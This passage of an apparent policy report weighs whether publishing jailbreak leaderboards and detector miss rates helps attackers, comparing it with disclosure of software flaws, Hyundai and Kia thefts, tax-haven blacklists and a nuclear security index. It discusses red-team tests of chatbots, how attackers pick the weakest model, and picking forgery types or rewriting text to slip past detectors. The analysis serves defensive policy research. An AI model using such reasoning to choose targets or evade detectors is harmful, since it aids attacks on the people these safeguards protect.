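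The researchers tested ten finished products, several of which run on another company's model. The results therefore cover the instructions and filters that a child or an attacker would meet, which a ranking of models leaves out. But the researchers posed as 13-year-olds, and an adult might get different answers. Users who hide their purpose might also get more help, as Tech Against Terrorism found in its own test.

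An untrained attacker can use this kind of result without further work, because someone who reads that a free phone app nearly always helps only has to open it. If they read instead that a model is vulnerable to universal jailbreaks, they would still have to find one. In Gray Swan's November contest, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants managed to break any model, although many may not have tried for long. The people most at risk are the targets of the violence, who have no say in which chatbot the attacker uses.

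But because so many of the chatbots failed, naming them was of little use to attackers. If eight of ten chatbots will help, an attacker who tries them in random order needs an average of (10 + 1) ÷ (8 + 1), or about 1.2 attempts, to find one. A perfect ranking would save about a fifth of an attempt. A parent looking for one of the two that usually refuse would have to test an average of (10 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1), or about 3.7 chatbots, and most parents wouldn't know how to do that or want to.

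The balance would reverse if the companies improved. If only one chatbot in ten were weak, the attacker would need 5.5 tries on average to find it without a ranking, while the parent would need only 1.1 to find a safe one. A named list is therefore easiest to justify when most products are bad, and becomes riskier as more of them improve. A publisher who repeats a test every year could reasonably name every product at first and later name only those that pass, although by then readers could probably guess which ones were missing.

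CCDH's summary, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reprints, mentions a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT for possible links to violence, and the company banned the account but didn't tell the police. The shooting allegedly followed months later. Besides making its chatbot refuse, a company can watch for threats and report them. A chatbot that sometimes answers but is monitored this way could be a worse choice for an attacker than one that refuses more often but isn't monitored. The scores in the CCDH and CNN test wouldn't show this difference.

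### Detectors, where the attacker chooses the forgery

Banks use software to check that a face on camera belongs to a live person and isn't a photograph or mask. Schools and publishers use software to detect AI-written text, and news organisations check videos for signs of forgery. As with prompt injection, the defender chooses the system, so the attacker usually has to get past one particular detector. A table showing that a different bank's detector is worse may be useless to the attacker.

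What the attacker can choose is the type of forgery. Suppose a detector misses 1% of nine types and 41% of a tenth. Its average miss rate is:

(9 × 1% + 41%) ÷ 10 = 5%

A criminal who saw only the average would expect to succeed in about one attempt in 20, but one who saw the results by type would choose the tenth type and succeed in about two in five. If the bank allowed three independent tries, that choice would raise the criminal's chance of succeeding at least once from 14% to 79%.

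For a publisher, naming detectors is often less risky than naming the types of forgery that defeat them. But a bank that mostly faces one kind of fraud would want to know how well a product detects it, so the publisher could give those results to banks privately. This would be more practical than restricting a ranking of chatbots, because there are far fewer banks than chatbot users and regulators already know who the banks are.

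This precaution fails if the criminal can buy the detector or use it online, because they can then try every type of forgery in private, as malware authors did with antivirus programs. Any student with access to a free AI-text detector can likewise keep rewriting an essay until it is no longer flagged, so publishing the miss rate makes hardly any difference. The published false-alarm rate is valuable to students who have been wrongly accused because of the detector's result.

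### When a published score is most useful to an attacker

Scores help an attacker most when they reveal one weak system among many strong ones. The attacker must also be able to use that system or find out which victims use it, and testing systems privately must be expensive or risky enough to make someone else's results worth having. For jailbreaks, the system must also be capable enough to help with the task. Results are even more dangerous when they show which type of attack works on a named system.

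The danger lasts as long as the weakness does. A company can move its agents to another model in a few weeks, but a bank may keep the same face-checking software for years.

Finally, it matters whether the people at risk can act on the score. A firm that learns its agent is easy to hijack can replace it, and a parent can delete an app. Someone living near the target of a planned bombing can't protect themselves by reading FAR.AI's leaderboard, and has to rely on a developer or a government to act.

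## What happened when other fields published who was weakest

The jailbreak leaderboards are too new for anyone to have measured what attackers did with them. Other fields have published weaknesses for much longer, and in some, researchers have compared behaviour before and after publication. The best data is on software flaws and car thefts, but in both cases attackers learned how to attack as well as what to target. Tax blacklists and a public index of nuclear security look more like a jailbreak ranking, because they name weak countries without explaining how to exploit them, but there is much less evidence about their effects.

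### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tries to explain why experts disagree so sharply about secrecy. Computer security specialists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire thinks each camp is right under its own assumptions. He sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

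| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: choose carefully who learns it |

Swire then asks how long a secret will probably last. A pit covered with leaves will catch the first attacker, but not the tenth if the first nine have told others about it. His model therefore includes how well the hidden defence works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much an attacker learns from each, how much attackers tell one another, and how much the defender can change the defence between attacks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical", since it rates these factors only as high or low.

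By this reasoning, an organised group like Boko Haram should soon find out which AI model is weakest even if that is kept secret, but secrecy may delay a lone attacker long enough to matter.

A ranking that names models probably belongs in the bottom right of the table, at least when buyers don't already know which models are weak. Swire recommends sharing information selectively in that case, which is difficult when thousands of companies are buying chatbots.

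One reader, Byrden (2004), objected in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that the original paradox is too simple because it assumes disclosure covers every detail, which supporters of disclosure don't recommend. His point applies to rankings too, since a publisher can name a weak model and still withhold the jailbreak prompts.

Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), separates the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition. The two can conflict. A developer has a commercial reason to want a ranking published if its model is at the top and hidden if its model is last, whether or not publishing it would make the public safer.

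### Software flaws: attacks before and after publication

An announcement of a software flaw usually names the product and partly describes the flaw, so attackers learn both what to target and something about how to attack it. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. Their data came from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in.

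On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. But when Arora and colleagues allowed for the time since publication and patching, they found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks. A patch for an unpublished flaw was followed by a spike in attacks, which then faded. The spike probably occurred because a patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old program with the new one, while many users have yet to install the patch.

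Honeypots are good for studying attackers because the decoys have no customers who might install the patch and drop out of the data. But they record attempted attacks rather than damage. A flaw could attract more attacks after a patch is released and still do less harm if most of them reach computers that are no longer vulnerable.

Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), instead used data from real computers to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is public. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched old records for the first time each file had appeared on a customer's machine. eWeek reports that the records came from 11 million systems whose owners had agreed to share data with Symantec, the security company where both researchers worked.

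One study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws became public, between 2008 and 2011. Eleven of them were not previously known to have been exploited that early. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before the flaw became public, and 312 days before on average. After publication, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these results. Secrecy had failed for all 18 flaws, since someone was already exploiting them and the victims had no warning. But publication let far more attackers exploit them. Neither the 312 days nor the 100,000 is typical of flaws in general, because the researchers selected flaws that had been exploited early, and the 100,000 is the most extreme case.

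The increase in attacks also doesn't mean there were more victims. The data came from people who used Symantec's antivirus software, and antivirus companies can block an attack much more easily once they know about the flaw. A few unnoticed attacks on chosen targets before publication could do more damage than thousands of blocked attacks afterwards.

A before-and-after count also can't show how much it matters how flaws are published. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares full disclosure, in which everyone gets a flaw's details at once, with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. According to a class summary from Temple University, the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies. Full disclosure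 moved them earlier and shortened the period in which the flaw was useful.

This is compatible with Bilge and Dumitras's findings, because they compared publication with no publication. Together, the studies suggest that if a flaw will become public anyway, withholding the details mostly gains time, which is valuable if someone uses it to make repairs.

None of these studies isolates the effect of naming the weak product. To do that, researchers would need announcements that named a product with a serious flaw but gave no clue to what the flaw was. Most software announcements give attackers more information than a table of jailbreak scores does, so the surges in attacks are a poor guide to the effect of publishing such a table.

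Closed AI models also have no real equivalent to the spike in attacks after a software patch, because no users are left on the old version. Open-weight models are closer to ordinary software, except that some people keep the old copy because it is easier to jailbreak.

### Hyundai and Kia: a weakness that spread by video

Most cars sold in the United States have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 model lines, compared with 96% for all other manufacturers combined, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025). The institute analyses claims data from American insurers.

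Videos on social media then showed people how to steal the cars. The institute measures theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, where one car insured for a year counts as one vehicle year. For cars from model years 2011 to 2022, the rates were:

| Cars and period | Theft claims per 1,000 vehicle years |
|---|---|
| All manufacturers, 2019 to 2024 | under 3 |
| Hyundai and Kia, before 2020 | close to the average for all manufacturers |
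| Hyundais and Kias most at risk, at their worst | more than 37 |
| The same group, December 2024 | nearly 11 for Hyundai, 10 for Kia |

The rate for the most exposed cars peaked at more than 12 times the national average. The institute attributes the rise only partly to the videos. Rates for the two brands had been climbing since mid-2020, and the institute doesn't compare places or months in which people saw the videos with those in which they didn't.

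### Was it the target or the method?

Before the videos, anyone could find out which models lacked immobilisers, and some of those cars had been on the road for nearly a decade. Yet the two brands' theft rates stayed close to average until 2020. This suggests that public information about which cars were vulnerable did little harm by itself, though few potential thieves may have looked for it.

The videos combined the make of car with the trick for starting it, in a form that people with no experience could follow. Each piece of information is more useful with the other. If a trick worked on one parked car in 25, for example, a thief who knew the trick but not the make would have to try 25 cars on average, while one who knew both could go straight to the right car. A thief who knew only the make still couldn't start the engine.

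The same logic suggests that a jailbreak ranking becomes more useful to attackers as working jailbreaks become easier to find. Someone who has copied attacks from a forum is like the thief who knows the trick and needs a car. If a publisher names models, withholding its prompts therefore protects them less when other people are already circulating prompts that work.

Events after the repair are better evidence of how information about targets affects theft. In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering a software upgrade that stops the car from starting unless a key is in the ignition. It activates only when the driver locks the car with the key fob. Upgraded cars also get a window sticker to warn thieves.

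The institute compared upgraded and non-upgraded cars in 2023 and 2024, adjusting for the model, the state, the number of vehicles in the area, the driver's age and sex, and several other factors. Upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. But they had 50% more vandalism claims, perhaps because thieves damaged the cars breaking in before finding that the trick no longer worked.

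If that explanation is right, thieves were acting on outdated information about which cars to target. They broke into cars of a make they recognised, and the owners still had to pay for broken windows. On the institute's figures, the upgrade reduced the total number of theft and vandalism claims only if non-upgraded cars had fewer than 92 vandalism claims for every 100 theft claims. Even if the total did not fall, the upgrade could be well worth having if vandalism claims cost much less than theft claims.

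A jailbreak ranking could also send attackers to a model that its developer had already fixed, but the consequences would be much milder. The model would refuse their requests, the developer might notice the attackers, and no innocent person's property would be damaged.

The 46% may overstate the upgrade's effect, because owners who got it may also have parked more carefully, which the institute couldn't adjust for. But theft claims for cars without the upgrade fell too, particularly in late 2024, possibly because thieves had lost interest in the two brands. If the upgrade helped cause that decline, the comparison understates its benefit. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) had earlier estimated that the upgrade cut theft rates by more than half.

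The repair also reached owners slowly. By December 2024, nearly two years after the launch, Hyundai had installed it in 41% of the eligible cars in the institute's database. Even a simple, free software repair leaves many targets if each owner has to bring the car in.

### Tax havens: does a blacklist frighten money away or advertise?

Governments and international bodies have long published lists of countries that help people hide money or avoid tax. Those looking for the weakest rules may be tax evaders or money launderers, and the defenders are the governments that lose revenue. A blacklist might drive money away from the listed countries by making banks and investors nervous, but people with money to hide might also use it to choose where to take it.

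In *Did blacklisting hurt the tax havens?*, Kudrle (2009) tested the effects of three blacklists. One came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and two came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. He tracked eight measures of banking activity as havens went on and came off the lists. He used ARIMA models, which predict each series from its own past, to check whether listing shifted it from its expected course.

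The results varied widely. Arel-Bundock, Crasnic and colleagues interpret them as showing no apparent effect on banking investment into or out of the listed havens. They add that the threat of a listing may still have pushed some governments to change their behaviour.

Later research on FATF's lists seemed to find the opposite. A 2019 study by Morse reported that listing a country significantly reduced its banks' cross-border liabilities, which include deposits from abroad. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, re-examined that result and concluded that it came largely from an imbalanced sample. If the listed and unlisted countries differ too much, a difference that was already there can look like an effect of the list. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the evidence for economic damage as mixed at best.

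The European Union started its own list of tax havens in late 2017. Havens called it arbitrary and too harsh, while campaigners for tax justice called it too limited, according to Brookings' *Did the EU's attempt to name and shame tax havens into behaving better work?*. A World Bank paper, *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting* (2023), measures the list's effects by comparing countries just on either side of a cut-off, and by comparing changes over time in targeted countries with changes elsewhere. It finds only limited improvements in how the targeted countries governed tax after four years, and no clear effect on offshore wealth or shifted profits. It mainly attributes this to poor targeting, since the EU had left out most of the places that held the money.

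None of these results shows that a blacklist worked as an advertisement, but they don't rule it out. Kudrle measured total flows. If a listing drove out 5% of a haven's deposits and attracted the same amount from people who wanted secrecy, the total wouldn't change, although the money would be dirtier. To detect this, a researcher would need to know who owned the deposits, which the owners pay to keep private.

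A simpler explanation is that customers learned very little from a blacklist. Havens sell their services openly, and there were many lists. Arel-Bundock and colleagues mention a 2008 list from the International Monetary Fund with 52 jurisdictions, and another from the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, with more than 90. Someone rich enough to need a haven could also hire an adviser to find one. Boko Haram similarly had expert help from its outside trainers.

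The lists did change some government behavior. *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?* finds that countries the EU selected for review were significantly more likely to join the Inclusive Framework, an international forum on tax rules, and estimates that the forum is about 15% larger as a result. Joining a forum is much easier than giving up a profitable business. An AI developer under pressure from a ranking might likewise look for the easiest visible response, such as blocking the attacks in that particular test.

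### The nuclear security index: ranking the rules but not the guards

In January 2012, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, ranked countries by nuclear security, even though a low-ranked country losing enough plutonium for a bomb could be far worse than any car theft. The *NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index* (2012) gave each of the 32 countries with at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material a score from 0 to 100 and listed them by name. Australia came first with 94, and the lowest score was 37.

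The index combined 18 indicators in five categories: how much material a country held and at how many sites, what protection it required, its international commitments, how well it carried them out at home, and social conditions such as corruption and instability. NTI published every country's score in each category and offered the complete results as a spreadsheet, so a reader could see which countries scored lowest on security measures and which had the most corruption.

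NTI's co-chairman, the former senator Sam Nunn, said in *NTI Launches Nuclear Materials Security Index* that terrorists "will go where the material is most vulnerable". He used this to argue for action in every country, because a single weak country endangers all the others. FAR.AI makes the same argument about attackers who look for the weakest model. Critics of rankings can use the same reasoning in both cases to argue that publishing a ranking helps attackers choose a target.

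NTI deals with the danger mainly by leaving out sensitive details. The 2012 report says that the index doesn't review the "guns, guards, and gates" at each facility, and that information about security at particular sites should stay secret. In a section on transparency, NTI asks countries to publish the broad outlines of their security arrangements, declare how much material they have, and invite international reviews. It doesn't ask them to publish the specific procedures that protect the material, because doing so could compromise security.

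The sources are public too. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which partnered with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), worked mostly from material such as laws, official reports and news. Governments could check and correct their own data, and more than half of the 32 did so for the first edition. NTI says 26 of 49 countries and areas took part for the 2023 edition. A determined thief could have gathered much of the same information with a great deal of work.

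This makes the index much less useful for choosing a target than a jailbreak ranking. It scores the protection that a country's rules require, which a site can fall short of or exceed. The material was at hundreds of sites in 32 countries, an average of at least six per country. A thief who picked a country from the table would still have to pick a site without knowing how many guards it had, whereas someone who picks an AI model from a leaderboard only has to open an account.

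The total score can also mislead a thief. The United Kingdom tied for tenth with a total of 79. It scored 100 for security and control measures but only 12 for quantities and sites, the lowest of all 32 countries, because it held a lot of material in many places. *How Accurate is the NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index?*, from India's IDSA, argues that the scoring favours small countries with small stocks. The objection is reasonable if readers take the ranking as a measure of how well each country guards its material, although a large stock at many sites does create more opportunities for theft.

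The AI equivalent would be to rank developers by their published rules and commitments, such as whether they test each release for jailbreaks, invite outside testers and set a deadline for repairs. This would put some pressure on the weakest companies while giving attackers only a hint about which model would break. But buyers would learn much less from it than from a test of the models, since a company with excellent rules can still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

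NTI still ranks only some of what it assesses. In the 2026 edition, described in *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment*, it ranks 22 countries on how well they secure weapons-usable material against theft, and 48 countries and areas on how well they protect nuclear facilities against sabotage. It also reviews the security of radioactive sources in 175 countries and Taiwan, but doesn't score or rank them.

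### Did the ranked countries improve?

Nobody seems to have measured whether thieves read the index. It scores laws, commitments and conditions rather than thefts, so even a large improvement in scores wouldn't show how many attempted thefts the index had prevented or encouraged.

The record on repair is mixed. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in the first edition of the index to 22 in the latest. Getting rid of the material is the most complete repair, because it leaves nothing to steal. But 19 countries and Taiwan had already done this before the index existed, and world leaders held nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016, so we can't credit much of the decline to the index.

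The timing doesn't suggest that regular ranking kept up the pressure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in 2016 that seven countries had given up their weapons-usable nuclear material in the two years before the 2014 edition, but only Uzbekistan had done so between that edition and the next. It also found no improvement since 2014 in several areas, including physical protection at sites and preventing insider theft. In 2023, it found that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material had fallen by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history. The 2026 findings, in *What does nuclear security leadership look like?*, include declines in the United States and Russia.

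Countries might have done even worse without the index. As with the jailbreak rankings, there is no comparison group, because NTI ranks every country that has the material.

### Comparing the cases

The effects of publication seem to depend most on whether and how quickly the weak party can fix the weakness, whether attackers already knew about it, and who suffers if nobody fixes it.

| | Can the weak party repair it? | How fast? | Already known? | Who bears the harm? |
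|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Yes, with a patch | As fast as users install it | Sometimes to a few attackers | Mostly users of the product |
| Hyundai and Kia | Yes, with the owner's help | 41% of eligible Hyundais in nearly two years | The missing part was; the trick spread later | Owners and insurers |
| Tax haven | Yes, by changing its laws | Little change in four years under the EU list | Widely | Other countries' taxpayers |
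| Nuclear material | Yes, by guarding or removing it | Years | Partly, from public sources | People in any country |
| Closed AI model | Yes | One attack quickly; layered safeguards in a year or more | To organised attackers, probably | Mostly outsiders |
| Open-weight AI model | Only in new releases | Never for downloaded copies | Often | Mostly outsiders |

The largest increases in attacks came when many people learned something they hadn't known before. A few attackers had been exploiting the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied for months before publication let everyone do so. Car thieves gained a trick that beginners could copy. The blacklists mostly contained information that people with money to hide could already find, and researchers have found no consistent effect on where the money went. For a jailbreak ranking, how many people learn something new therefore matters more than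 whether the information was technically public.

But the table also shows why the tax evidence shouldn't reassure publishers too much. Tax haven customers are often rich and well advised. The lone attackers most likely to learn something from a jailbreak ranking are more like the people watching a car-theft video, although a ranking, unlike the video, doesn't teach them the method.

The differences in the last column affect who will press for repairs. A driver whose Kia keeps getting stolen has good reason to get the upgrade and complain to the company. A tax haven earns money from its weakness while other countries lose money, so it has little reason to change unless someone threatens to penalize it. An AI developer is somewhere between the two. It doesn't suffer directly when a stranger uses its model to plan an attack, and a model that seldom refuses may please some honest customers.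 But the developer can lose buyers or face government restrictions, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

Buyers of AI models also differ in how much they need jailbreak resistance. A bank would be embarrassed if its chatbot gave a customer instructions for making a weapon, so it has a reason to choose a resistant model. But a software company whose model is used only by trusted staff may lose nothing by choosing the weakest one if it is cheaper or better at the work. If most of a developer's customers are like this, the developer will lose few sales because of a low rank, and it will have about as much reason to act on the ranking as a tax haven has to act on a blacklist.
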